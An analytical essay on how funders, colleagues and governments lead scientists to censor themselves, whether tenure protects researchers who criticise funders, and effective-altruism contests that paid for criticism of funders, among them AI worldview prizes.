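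The companies would probably not have paid if a firewall had removed their influence over topics. Before agreeing to pay, they questioned the scientists at length and wanted to know what would happen if the results were bad. Sponsors sometimes accept a good deal of separation, as car makers do at the Health Effects Institute. But a voluntary donor gives partly because it likes the topic, so removing its influence over topics also removes part of its reason to give. A university negotiating with a single company cannot compel payment, as the government can through a levy.

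Even the strictest of these terms would apply only to this fund. A scientist choosing the fund's research questions might hope for a separate grant from one of the same companies, and so leave breast cancer off the list without telling anyone why.

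## How often scientists censor themselves, and whom they fear

A scientist who leaves breast cancer off a list of research questions to avoid annoying an alcohol company is unlikely to write down the reason. To learn how often this happens, researchers have to ask scientists what they hold back or look for signs of self-censorship in their writing.

Scientists can hold back in several ways. A nutritionist might write "energy-dense products" instead of "sugary drinks" in a grant application and then run the trial she had planned. She might drop the trial, or run it and never publish the result. A student who has heard what happens to people who annoy drinks companies might choose another subject. Rewording may have very little effect on what the public learns, but the student's decision could mean the loss of a career's worth of research, so a survey that adds these together can be misleading.

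### Changing words and dropping topics

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes. That autumn a congressional staff member mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants, mostly for research on sexual behaviour and drug use. A conservative Christian lobby group later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed the grants and defended them all, and none lost funding.

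About three years later, Kempner (2008) surveyed the scientists involved for *The Chilling Effect*. Half had since removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of new applications. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one wrote. Another 7 per cent had reframed their studies to make them less sensitive, and 17 per cent had dropped a study or decided not to renew one. Two of the 82 respondents had left grant-dependent posts for ones with guaranteed salaries, one had gone abroad, and one had given up academic research.

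These scientists feared Congress more than they feared the NIH, whose staff often recommended the new wording. Most saw the change as cosmetic, though one said the advice could amount to "doing a different project". All but eight had already applied to the NIH again, because only federal grants could pay for research on the scale they wanted. About 10 per cent said the attack had strengthened their commitment to the work, but they censored themselves too.

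Scientists also censored themselves in 2025, when the Trump administration cancelled thousands of grants and federal agencies began checking applications for unwelcome words. In a survey by SciOPS, an Arizona State University panel of academic scientists, 55 per cent said they had edited keywords in their proposals. Almost half had reframed a research topic and more than a third had abandoned plans for at least one, according to The Conversation's *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*. As in Kempner's survey, more scientists changed their wording than dropped a topic.

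When scientists reword their grant proposals, it is harder to tell what else has changed. Government Executive (2026) reported that the number of National Science Foundation (NSF) grants mentioning "climate change" fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025. NSF staff had approved fewer grants on the subject, but mentions of "extreme weather" also rose over that period. Trent Ford, the Illinois state climatologist, now writes about "weather extremes" in his proposals, and said that not naming what he studies "feels dirty".

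Some of the rewording was required rather than anticipatory self-censorship, because NIH guidance in 2025 told staff to have diversity language removed from some grants. In 1,967 NIH grants compared between 2024 and 2025, such language disappeared from abstracts at ten times the rate of other words, according to BMJ Group. In a larger set of 17,701 grants, however, the steepest fall came between October and November 2024, before the new administration took office. Researchers may have been preparing for the new administration, although a different mix of grants could also explain a one-month drop.

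The best evidence that researchers adapt to a funder without instruction comes from economics, where authors circulate working papers before journals review them. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, compared American universities that depend heavily on the NSF with those that depend on it less, before and after the government's list of unwelcome words came out in early 2025. The share of abstracts that used a listed word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 7.5 percentage points at the dependent universities relative to the others. This is a large drop, because only about 15 per cent of the dependent universities' abstracts used such words over the six years of the study.

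The drop was just as large among papers that acknowledged no NSF grant. The government had no control over what those papers contained, so their authors were probably thinking about future grants. But when Rohner and colleagues followed individual economists over time, the drop was smaller and less certain (4.6 points, *p* = 0.059). The estimates for full papers were less precise than those for abstracts. Some economists may have changed how they described their research more than what they studied.

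Researchers also avoid topics because of laws that barely cover research. By late 2025, 21 American states had laws or policies restricting how universities teach subjects such as race and gender. Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield (2026), in *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, found that 29 per cent of respondents from those states had avoided some research topics because of state law or policy. The odds of reporting this were about twice as high for researchers in education and nursing as for social scientists, and much lower for mathematicians, as one would expect if the laws were the cause. One respondent reported that administrators had recently told staff not to research certain things, so not all of the avoidance was anticipatory.

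### Withholding results

When a funder tries to suppress a result, other researchers who hear about it may start to censor themselves. In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) asked researchers who had published trials on diet, exercise, smoking, alcohol, drugs and sexual health whether their funders had interfered. Eighteen of the 98 who answered reported at least one attempt. Most often, the funder had been reluctant to see unfavourable results published.

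Most of the offending funders were government agencies. Agencies whose main business was not research had funded nine of the eighteen, and public research agencies had funded five. An agency that runs a health programme has a stake in whether the programme seems to work. McCrabb and colleagues also cite an inquiry by Stephen Sedley, a retired British judge, which found that Parliament had made a decision about minimum alcohol prices without seeing important findings whose publication the Department of Health had deliberately delayed.

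No author with industry or philanthropic funding reported any interference. This is weak evidence that such funders rarely interfere, because the published percentages imply that only about 30 of the 98 trials had industry, philanthropic or mixed funding. If companies funded ten of those, there could easily be no reports of interference among them even if it occurred in a quarter of all company-funded trials. The survey also started from published papers, so it missed any trial that a funder had kept from being published.

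### When the funder is the one to fear

In a 2007 memo to his director general, Arata Kochi, the World Health Organization's malaria chief, complained about the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. According to McNeil (2008), in *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*, Kochi called the foundation's money crucial but wrote that many of the world's leading malaria scientists were now "locked up in a 'cartel'" in which each one's funding was linked to that of the others. Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* summarised his argument that this gave the scientists a vested interest in protecting one another's work, which was making independent opinions hard to get. The foundation rejected this argument.

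Kochi described a reason for scientists to stay quiet but did not show that any of them had. He also had an interest in the dispute, since he feared that the foundation would take over his agency's role in making policy. The foundation had done a great deal for the field. According to The Pharma Letter's *Dispute over Gates Foundation control of malaria drug R&D* (2008), it had spent about $1.2 billion on malaria research since 2000, whereas the yearly average in the 1990s had been $84 million. Without the foundation, many of the scientists in the supposed cartel might have had little money for malaria research.

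Still, his argument explains how people can fear a funder that never threatens anyone. A malaria scientist who criticises a colleague's vaccine may later need that colleague's support for a joint grant. The foundation's staff may not know about the criticism, and might even have welcomed it. A field's topics can also change without fear, because researchers can follow the money towards a funder's goal without hiding any doubts. After Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria in 2007, the foundation put much of its effort into a vaccine to stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease, according to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting Research*.

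*Fair Game* (Cassidy, Loussouarn and Pisac, 2013), a study of gambling research, drew on accounts from 109 researchers, industry members and people who use research to make policy. It found that the field depended heavily on industry support and that funding programmes favoured banal questions. Researchers could devise critical alternatives only if they were willing "to remain unfunded", according to Goldsmiths' summary of the study. Interviewees also said that the industry gave data only to trusted academics who kept to "safe" topics, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. Research on "problem gamblers" was safer than research on the companies' products because it directed attention to individuals.

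In a 2014 blog post for LSE, the team wrote that promising scholars were leaving gambling research, and asked who would defend young researchers when the industry paid other academics to criticise their work. A survey of gambling researchers would miss the scholars who had left, and the remaining researchers would probably be more comfortable with the industry.

Gambling companies could fairly say that nobody had to take their money, since the European Research Council, for example, paid for Cassidy's study. They could also say that research on problem gamblers may help people who badly need it. But a public grant does not give a researcher access to a company's records of who bets and how much. The interviews give reasons why researchers might avoid certain questions but don't show how many did. Britain's new levy should provide a better test, because public money is now available to researchers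 who had given up on the subject. If they return and study the companies' products, it becomes more likely that fear of losing industry funding had kept them away.

### Fear of colleagues, activists and governments

The main rival view is that scientists do much of the censoring themselves, often for decent reasons. In *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) argue that scientists censor to protect themselves, spare their colleagues or prevent harm to vulnerable groups. They cite a national survey of American academics in which 34 per cent said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, while only 4 to 11 per cent had been disciplined or threatened with discipline for their teaching or research. Al-Gharbi (2023), a co-author of the paper, reports that a quarter of respondents to the same survey said they were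 very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications.

Colleagues have more ways to hurt a scientist than most funders do, and a scientist who changes funders still has the same colleagues. They review papers and grant applications, sit on hiring committees and decide whom to invite to conferences. Students and strangers can also attack a scientist on social media. In surveys that Clark, Jussim and colleagues cite, between 9 and 25 per cent of academics supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings, as did 43 per cent of doctoral students.

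Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, asked professors about ten controversial claims, such as that men and women differ psychologically because of evolution. The professors rated from 0 to 100 their risk of various consequences if they stated their views openly. The average rating was 64 for attacks on social media, 55 for ostracism by peers and 53 for insulting labels, but only 18 for being fired. Tenured professors were as worried as untenured ones. For nearly all the claims, professors who believed the claim were more reluctant to share their view. A field could therefore appear to reject a claim that many of its members privately believe.

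The professors may have overestimated the danger, because most of them thought research should not be suppressed on moral grounds and felt contempt for colleagues who petitioned for it. If so, they resemble the people in Bachrach and Baratz's footnote who misjudge what the powerful want. However, a minority of colleagues can still frighten the rest by starting petitions.

Interviews across several fields also support the rival view. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) gives the full account of interviews from 2002 and 2003 with researchers at leading American departments, in fields from microbiology to sociology. An early report appeared in *Science* in 2005 (Kempner, Perlis and Merz). The researchers cited the expectation of some sanction more often than any other constraint. CBS News reported that about half felt constrained by formal limits, such as the restrictions on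 stem-cell research, but even more mentioned unwritten rules. They learned those rules from stories about colleagues whose careers had suffered.

The rival view is probably right about the subjects these surveys cover. But Clark and colleagues chose their ten claims by asking psychologists what was taboo, and the answers were mainly about race and sex. Soft-drink companies have no stake in whether sex differences evolved. The researchers also didn't ask about funders separately, and mentioned grants only as one example in a question about career-damaging bias. Their survey therefore can't show whether a nutritionist running a trial on sugar would see her colleagues or a drinks company as the greater threat to it.

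It is also hard to separate politicians and activists from funders. One alcohol researcher told Kempner's team about a colleague who studied whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation. When a state council on drug and alcohol abuse found out, the colleague lost his state funding and "just totally got out of the field". Opponents of controlled drinking had made the subject taboo, but they drove him out through his grant. Researchers in Kempner's later survey and in the economics papers also feared a government that was paying for research. Political scientists polled in 2025 were more worried about harassment, according to Times Higher Education's *US scholars self-censoring due to fear of being harassed* (2025), and changing funders would not protect them from that.

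### What the surveys miss

The main surveys asked such different questions that nobody should average their results. In the table, quotation marks show the original wording.

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempner and colleagues, 2002–03 | 41 US academics | 43% | Whether they or a colleague "ever shied away from a topic because it seemed off-limits" | Expected sanctions were the constraint they cited most |
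| Kempner, 2006 | 82 NIH grant holders | 51% | How they had changed their research practices after the controversy | 51% removed words; 17% dropped studies |
| McCrabb and colleagues | 104 authors of health trials | 50% | Seven questions on funders, such as whether one "asked to suppress certain findings" | 18% reported at least one attempt |
| Clark and colleagues, 2021 | 470 US psychology professors | 10% | "how reluctant would you feel about sharing your beliefs on this topic openly?" | Averages of 26 to 50 out of 100 |
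| Ruediger and colleagues, 2025 | 4,003 US academics | 3% | Whether, because of state law or policy, "I have avoided pursuing certain topics in my research" | 20% overall; 29% in states with restrictive laws |
| SciOPS, since 2025 | 280 US scientists | — | Whether they had censored themselves out of concern for their work or career | 55% edited keywords; over a third abandoned topics |

Only about half of the people who received these surveys answered them, and in some cases far fewer. McCrabb and colleagues calculated that the true share of authors whose funders had interfered could be as low as 9 per cent, if none of the non-respondents had experienced interference, or as high as 59 per cent, if all of them had. The survey by Ruediger and colleagues had a response rate of 3 per cent. About 800 people said they had avoided topics, which is 0.4 per cent of the 225,663 addresses that received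 the survey, so by the same calculation the true share could be anywhere from 0.4 per cent to nearly everyone. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer such a survey, and frightened people less likely. Three scientists refused to take part in Kempner's study because they feared that someone might subpoena the data.

These surveys also draw their samples from people who are still in research, such as professors, authors and grant holders. A student who wanted to study gambling but chose another subject will appear, if at all, as a contented researcher in another field. Kempner and colleagues deliberately interviewed successful academics, who knew how to stay out of trouble, so their only information about people who had left came from colleagues' stories.

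Respondents may also fail to notice how they have adapted. As Kempner and colleagues point out, nobody can report avoiding a question that never occurred to them. Rohner and colleagues instead compared papers from before and after a change in policy, which doesn't depend on what authors remember or admit. But this method shows only how authors responded to the change, so it can't show what economists were already avoiding in 2024.

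Surveys can also overcount self-censorship. Every applicant adapts ideas to a funder's priorities, so Kempner counted a change as self-censorship only if the scientist blamed the political controversy for it. The rule is sensible, but scientists angry with Congress may have blamed the controversy for the loss of studies they would have dropped anyway. Ruediger and colleagues named state law in their question, which could have encouraged respondents to blame it.

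A scientist may rightly drop a study because it is weak, would put participants at risk, or could produce a result that helps someone do harm. Of Kempner and colleagues' 41 interviewees, 28 agreed that scientists should report the truth whatever its ethical or social implications, but 23 agreed that society may limit what scientists study. In Undark's *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science* (2023), Cory Clark said that silence meant to prevent harm could be laudable, but that scientists cannot be sure their predictions of harm are accurate. This uncertainty is a reason to explain such decisions publicly, as the scientists at Asilomar did.

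A better survey would ask scientists what they had planned for one particular study, whether it was feasible, whose reaction worried them, and whether they would go ahead if that person or organisation could do nothing in response. It would also include people who had recently left the field, whom a university could find through its old lists of doctoral students.

### What a safeguard against funders could achieve

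Suppose 100 researchers have each dropped a worthwhile study. Thirty did so only because of a funder and 50 only because of their colleagues, while 20 feared both and would have dropped the study for either reason. If a new source of money removed all fear of the funder, at most 30 studies would go ahead, because the other 70 researchers would still fear their colleagues. No survey provides real numbers for this calculation.

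Rates of self-censorship would differ greatly between subjects. For psychologists who study race or sex, removing a company's influence would probably change very little. It should matter more in gambling research, where companies supply both money and data and the inconvenient questions are about their own products. Even there, public money would help only researchers who did not also fear the government. A researcher who turns from a drinks company to the NIH for funding may have to avoid a different set of words.

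Kochi said that one funder supported most malaria research. In such a field, a firewall between the funder's staff and its grantees would still leave researchers with much of their fear of criticizing it, because the colleagues who review a critic's next application may depend on the same funder and may have their own reasons to protect its projects. Reviewers from outside the field would have less reason to protect them, but they would also know less about malaria.

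## Whether tenure protects researchers who criticise funders

Tenure, the permanent appointment that American universities give some professors after a trial period, protects a professor's job but not the grants that pay for much of experimental research. A tenured malaria scientist who criticised the Gates Foundation could keep their post but might lose the funding needed to run a laboratory.

### What tenure guarantees

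The usual American definition of tenure dates from 1940, when the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and an association of colleges agreed on a statement of principles. Under this definition, after a probationary period of up to seven years, a university may dismiss a professor only for adequate cause or, in extraordinary circumstances, because it has run short of money. Tenure "lays no claim whatever" to guarantee lifetime employment, the legal scholar William Van Alstyne wrote in a passage quoted by AAUP (2002). According to the 1940 statement, tenure should provide freedom in teaching and research, along with "a sufficient degree of economic security". The statement does not define "sufficient" or guarantee a laboratory, staff or promotion.

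Many medical scientists depend partly on soft money, which is grant funding for salaries or laboratory costs that stops when the grants end. Suppose a tenured nutritionist earns $150,000, half of it from grants, and her grants also pay $250,000 for two junior researchers and a technician. If she loses every grant and her university guarantees only its own half of her salary, tenure protects $75,000 of the $400,000 that paid her and her staff.

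Under policies issued between 2016 and 2019, Tufts University School of Medicine in Massachusetts required eight tenured scientists to raise half their salaries from outside. When they fell short, the school cut their pay, moved some of them to part-time status, and shrank or closed their laboratories, although they could still use other space. They sued. In *Henry H. Wortis & others vs. Trustees of Tufts College* (Kafker, 2024), the state's highest court held that tenure at the school did not guarantee laboratory space. The court found the promise of economic security ambiguous and sent the question of salaries back for more evidence. TaxProf Blog's *This round to the profs, BUT* (May 2026) reported that the professors had won.

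These professors had not brought in enough money. Nobody accused them of offending a funder, but a scientist who does may end up in the same position. To keep their laboratories, they also needed grants that covered the school's overheads at the rate the NIH pays. A grant from a charity that pays less towards overheads might therefore have saved a professor's salary but not her laboratory, which makes it harder to replace one funder with another.

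Like Tufts, many US medical schools limit the pay that tenure guarantees. *The Relationship between Tenure and Guaranteed Salary for U.S. Medical School Faculty* (Association of American Medical Colleges, 2010) reports that 38 per cent of schools that offered tenure to basic scientists in 2008 attached no financial guarantee to it, up from 24 per cent in 1999. For clinical faculty the figure rose from 29 to 41 per cent. Only seven of the 119 schools that gave basic scientists tenure guaranteed their whole salary. Drexel University's medical college had a "Tenure of Title", an honorary designation with no right to pay. By 2022, 42 per cent of medical schools offered no financial guarantee, according to a figure cited in *Trends in Faculty Tenure Status and Diversity in Academic Neurology Departments* (Futela, Kandala and colleagues, 2025).

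A smaller share of academics now have tenure. AAMC's *Tenure is declining in U.S. medical schools. Could this threaten academic freedom?* reports that the share of faculty at American universities with full-time tenured posts fell from 39 per cent in 1987 to 24 per cent in 2021. In medical schools, the tenured share fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to about 14 per cent in autumn 2023, according to AAUP's *Tenure and Contingency in US Medical Schools, Fall 2023*. Part of the fall in medicine came from hiring many more doctors who mainly treat patients. Basic scientists have kept more of their security. Of those with PhDs, 64 per cent were tenured or on the tenure track in 2022, down from 78 per cent in 1982.

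### Do tenured researchers take more risks?

In *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?* (2018), Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep tested whether 980 economists and finance professors tried bolder work after tenure, as one might expect if tenure frees researchers from fear. Between the second and tenth years after tenure, the professors' rate of publishing papers among the year's most cited tenth fell by 35 per cent, while their rate of publishing papers in the least cited tenth rose by 35 per cent. They were also no more likely than before to publish in a new subject area.

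Brogaard and colleagues concluded that tenured economists take fewer risks. A decline in effort or ideas may explain their figures better, because safer research should produce fewer failures as well as fewer successes. The researchers do not treat the result as an argument against tenure, which has other purposes.

Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 academics in 15 disciplines for five years on either side of tenure. After tenure, about two thirds took up at least one new topic, though almost everyone also continued an old one. Their papers became more novel, measured by unusual combinations of cited work, and a smaller share became highly cited. This looks more like the boldness that tenure's defenders hope for, but novelty rose gradually, with no sharp break at tenure, so seniority or experience could explain the rise. Many researchers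 would also take up a new topic in any five-year period.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found fewer highly cited papers after tenure, and economics was one of the disciplines in which Tripodi and colleagues saw output fall. Tripodi and colleagues also defined a new topic more narrowly. A labour economist who turned from minimum wages to immigration might count as exploring a new topic in their study, but not in the other, which sorted journals into a dozen broad areas such as labour economics and finance.

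Publication rates fell after tenure in mathematics, sociology and economics, but not in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry, which rely more on grants. Tripodi and colleagues did not establish why, but one plausible reason is that tenured biologists must keep publishing to be able to pay their staff, whereas mathematicians can work alone.

Neither study recorded whether the new work was likely to displease anyone. A paper can combine chemistry and archaeology in a new way without troubling any funder. A trial of giving up sugary drinks might use conventional methods and cite the usual papers, yet lose its author the support of every drinks company.

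### Do they speak more freely?

The psychology survey by Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues addresses candour more directly. Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones and as much fear of the consequences, including dismissal. According to Times Higher Education's *Psychologists self-censoring ‘taboo’ beliefs, survey finds*, the researchers explained that tenure does not protect against what psychologists fear most, such as ostracism and attacks on social media. That cannot explain the two groups' equal fear of dismissal, though neither group thought dismissal very likely.

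Some medical academics believe tenure makes people more outspoken. Vincent Pellegrini, an orthopaedic surgeon at Dartmouth, told the AAMC that it can give doctors the confidence to disagree with their health system's administrators, and that he had noticed colleagues censoring themselves. Aviad Haramati of Georgetown University saw this self-censorship especially in clinical departments, where tenure has declined most. Their impressions concern employers and politics more than funders, and clinical departments differ from others in many ways besides tenure.

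A survey that compares tenured with untenured professors can also miss a real effect, because the tenured professors have already been through a selection process. Suppose that of 100 junior researchers, 50 speak frankly and 50 keep quiet. Frank people make enemies, so universities give tenure to only 20 of them but to 40 of the quiet ones. If tenure then gives 10 of the quiet ones the confidence to speak, 30 of the 60 tenured professors will be frank. That is the same proportion as among the juniors, so the survey will show no difference, even though tenure led a quarter of the quiet researchers who received it to speak frankly.

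Habit could also hide the effect, because someone who has avoided annoying colleagues and funders for seven years may have built a career on safe topics. Universities also select for success with funders. Tufts mentioned Brent Cochran's "consistent record of grant support from NIH" in the letter giving him tenure in 1993, and praised Amy Yee's ability to obtain research funding in her letter in 1998. This is a reasonable criterion for scientists who need a laboratory, but it means that people who could not or would not please a funder were less likely to get the tenure that would let them safely criticise one.

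Researchers could separate these explanations by surveying the same people before the tenure decision and several years after it, including those who did not get tenure.

### Secure money instead of secure posts

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied the security of research funding in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) by comparing 73 scientists appointed in the mid-1990s by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, with 393 similarly accomplished scientists who had won early-career prizes and mostly relied on the NIH. HHMI chose people rather than projects and let them change direction. It appointed them for five years at a time, treated the first review leniently, and gave those it did not renew about two years of funding to wind down. NIH grants were usually shorter, tied to a described project, and hard to renew if the work had failed.

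After adjusting for differences between the groups, the study estimated that HHMI support increased scientists' output by 39 per cent and nearly doubled their number of papers in the most cited 1 per cent. They also published 35 per cent more papers that drew fewer citations than their least cited earlier work. We would expect this increase in both successes and failures if the scientists were taking bigger risks, but Brogaard and colleagues did not find the same pattern among tenured economists. The HHMI scientists also moved into topics new to them.

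This suggests that a laboratory scientist's willingness to explore depends more on secure research money than on a secure post, since many scientists in both groups would have had tenure or been close to it. HHMI's investigators also gained prestige and larger budgets, so the study cannot show how much the funder's patience alone mattered. It also did not test whether the investigators were willing to criticise HHMI. A scientist with five years of funding can offend every other funder in the field, but still has to be careful about offending the one that decides on renewal. HHMI sells no drugs, so it has little stake in most of the results, but a drinks company that copied its terms could pick nutritionists who already doubted the case against sugar and then give them complete freedom in their research.

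### Three disputes involving funders and donors

Nancy Olivieri, whose case Schafer used to argue against industry funding, was a professor at the University of Toronto and ran the blood disorders programme at the Hospital for Sick Children. Apotex, which made the drug she was testing, stopped the trials in 1996. It disputed her findings, and regulators in Europe and the United States later approved the drug. Olivieri published her results in 1998 despite the company's legal threats. In January 1999 the hospital removed her as head of the programme, but she remained a professor.

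The hospital restored much of her authority within weeks, after prominent specialists from abroad and her faculty association took up her case. A review for the hospital had criticised her for failing to report the risk to its ethics board, but in 2001 Ontario's medical regulator and an independent inquiry commissioned by the Canadian Association of University Teachers both cleared her. Her professorship gave her a position from which to defend herself, but to secure the programme and pay her lawyers she depended on other people who were willing to oppose a hospital and a drug company.

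In 2000 Toronto's Centre for Addiction and Mental Health offered David Healy, a psychiatrist in Wales, a post running its mood disorders programme, together with a professorship at the University of Toronto. That November, before he had started the job, he gave a lecture at the centre in which he said that Prozac could make some patients suicidal. A week later the centre withdrew the offer, telling him that his approach was not compatible with its goals. Eli Lilly, which made Prozac, was one of the centre's donors.

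The centre denied that any company had influenced the decision. Healy sued, and in the 2002 settlement he accepted its assurances but still maintained that the lecture had cost him the post. The university made him a visiting professor. No evidence showed that Lilly had asked for anything, and the centre's managers may simply have thought his views wrong or harmful to patients. Healy still had his post in Wales. But tenure begins after hiring, so it cannot help a scientist who stays quiet about a donor's product because she hopes to move to a hospital the donor supports.

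Joan Donovan had neither tenure nor a tenure-track post when she led a research project on online disinformation at Harvard's Kennedy School. In 2021 she obtained a large set of leaked Facebook documents and planned to publish them. That December, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, announced a $500 million gift to Harvard for a new institute. The school later told Donovan that her project had to end, and she left in 2023. In a complaint that year, she alleged that the school had pushed her out to please people connected with Facebook.

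Harvard called the allegations of donor interference false. It said that it had not fired Donovan, that its rules required a faculty member to lead any research project, and that it had looked for a faculty member to lead hers without success. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative denied any part in her departure, and the *Chronicle of Higher Education* later published an article that questioned parts of her account. The timing of the gift does not establish why the project ended. But by Harvard's own account, Donovan lost the project because she did not hold a faculty post. A tenured professor could have met that requirement but would still have needed money to pay the team.

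All three spoke out, so their cases cannot show how many others kept quiet. The cases may have affected colleagues who heard about them, since the scientists Kempner's team interviewed said they learned what was off limits from stories like these.

### Critical articles and critical trials

Job security should help researchers most when they need little besides a salary. A nutritionist with guaranteed full pay could read the published trials, conclude that soft-drink companies had played down the effects of sugar, and write an article that named them. If the companies then refused her every future grant, she could still go on writing. Economists and philosophers could work this way for most of their careers. Tenure removes one good reason for such researchers to stay silent, though it cannot give them the courage to speak.

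Tenure might protect the nutritionist's salary, but she would still need participants, equipment and several years of wages for her staff to run the trial of giving up sugary drinks. Her two junior researchers have no tenure and might lose their salaries. A considerate supervisor may avoid a quarrel with a funder for their sake. She may also want a committee that counts grants to promote her to full professor.

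A university could extend some of tenure's protection to a researcher's trial by guaranteeing her whole salary and paying her staff for a year or two after a funder withdrew, much as HHMI does when it ends an appointment. That would give her time to look for other funding, but it would not help if every likely funder had the same interest. Separate protection would be needed for students, research staff like Donovan, the large majority of medical faculty, and the many AI safety researchers who work outside universities, where tenure is not available.

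## Whether funders can pay for criticism of themselves

A researcher without tenure may find it easier to criticise a funder that offers to pay for the criticism. In 2022 and 2023 there were four such offers within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Each promised prizes to people who could show where the movement or its funders were wrong.

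A funder that pays for criticism of itself usually picks the judges too. Suppose a drinks company offers $50,000 for the best criticism of its obesity research. A statistician could show that the participant count in one of its trials was wrong, and a nutritionist could argue that the company should let somebody else choose the topics. The company can honestly prefer the statistician's entry, because it can correct the count within a week. The nutritionist may expect this and not enter.

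A charitable funder has a better reason than a commercial one to want criticism. A drinks company may profit from a mistake about sugar, but a charity that misjudges which programme saves the most lives has failed by its own standards. It should therefore welcome people who show it how to reach its goals, but it has less reason to reward people who object to those goals or to its control of the money.

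### The four contests

GiveWell recommends charities based on estimates of how much good they do per dollar. In September 2022 it asked for criticism of those estimates, and *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (2022) said that excellent entries could change how GiveWell allocated millions of dollars. GiveWell paid for all 49 entries that met its rules, with two first prizes of $20,000, eight honourable mentions of $5,000, and $500 for each of the rest.

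Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present won a first prize for criticising GiveWell's estimate for a water chlorination programme. They wanted GiveWell to include a study it had left out, revise some costs and check a calculation that looked wrong. GiveWell still preferred to leave out the study but agreed that the calculation probably contained a small error. It expected the estimate to change by very roughly 5 to 10 per cent.

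Noah Haber won the other first prize for a broader criticism. Suppose a well-studied programme does 10 units of good per dollar, while 20 poorly studied ones do 8 units each, with estimates that may be off by up to 4 units either way. Some of the 20 will probably look better than the well-studied programme, so a funder that always picks the highest estimate will tend to pick a worse programme. GiveWell already knew about this problem but had never fully dealt with it. GiveWell later published a plan for handling uncertainty and a response to an entry on iron fortification in India, both listed in EA Forum's *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest*.

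The criticism with the largest stated effect came before the contest. In July 2022 three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that GiveWell was wrong to assume that the benefits of treating children for worms stay constant over time. A treatment that adds $10 a year to someone's income for 40 years is worth $400 before discounting, but only about $331 if the gain shrinks by 1 per cent a year. GiveWell expected to lower its estimate by 10 to 30 per cent and thought this would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of past funding. GiveWell gave the institute $20,000 afterwards, so the prize cannot have prompted the work.

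The Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, ran a broader contest for criticism and "red teaming", or looking for weaknesses in a plan. In *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) argued that the movement produced too little critical work given how valuable such work was. In *Announcing a contest*, the same three, posting as Lizka, finm and jtm (2022), planned to distribute $100,000. The judges awarded $120,000.

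Alex Bates won the largest sum, $25,000, for rebuilding GiveWell's model and criticising how it handled uncertainty. Nuño Sempere won $5,000 for arguing that $200 million of criminal justice grants by Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, had done less good than its grants for global health. The contest therefore rewarded criticism of a major funder's biggest decisions.

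The most generous offer came from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's assumptions about AI. The fund published its probabilities and how far an entrant would have to move them to win. For example, it estimated a 15 per cent chance that, if someone built artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board) by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of its potential. An analysis that moved this estimate to 7 or 35 per cent would earn $500,000.

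These thresholds rewarded reassuring and alarming arguments alike, and made it harder for the fund to change the criteria later. But only its staff could say whether they had changed their minds. Entrants could also win by informing a panel of superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of prediction. An outside company would select the panel. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, before the contest closed. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

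Open Philanthropy then offered a replacement contest, open to work posted since the Future Fund's announcement (*Pre-announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews*, 2022). According to its *AI Worldviews Contest Rules* (2023), Open Philanthropy sponsored and administered the contest itself. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) named six winners, including essays arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years and that AI systems were unlikely to become deceptive by default.

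| Contest | Entries | Prizes | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, 2022 | 49 | $99,500, shared by all 49 | GiveWell | Some estimates changed; GiveWell expected to add or drop no charity |
| Criticism and Red Teaming, 2022 | 341 | $120,000 for 31 winners | A panel from the movement | Left to the organisations criticised |
| Future Fund, 2022 | — | Up to $1.5 million offered | Fund staff and superforecasters | The fund collapsed |
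| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | 135 | $225,000 for six winners | A panel including its own staff | Little change in the judges' views |

The last result comes from Schukraft's reply to a reader in the comments on *Announcing the Winners*, which said that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". The winners were more sceptical about AI risk than Open Philanthropy was, as one would expect in a contest for the best challenges to its views. The judges may have been stubborn, or they may have already known the arguments and found them weak. The contest could not show which, because the judges were assessing challenges to their own views.

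### Which criticism wins

Critics can point out an error of fact, such as the suspect calculation in GiveWell's water estimate, or an error of method, such as the one Haber described. They can also challenge a funder's aims or its right to control the money. The contests mostly rewarded criticism of facts and methods. Bates won $55,000 across three of them, each time for work on models or uncertainty.

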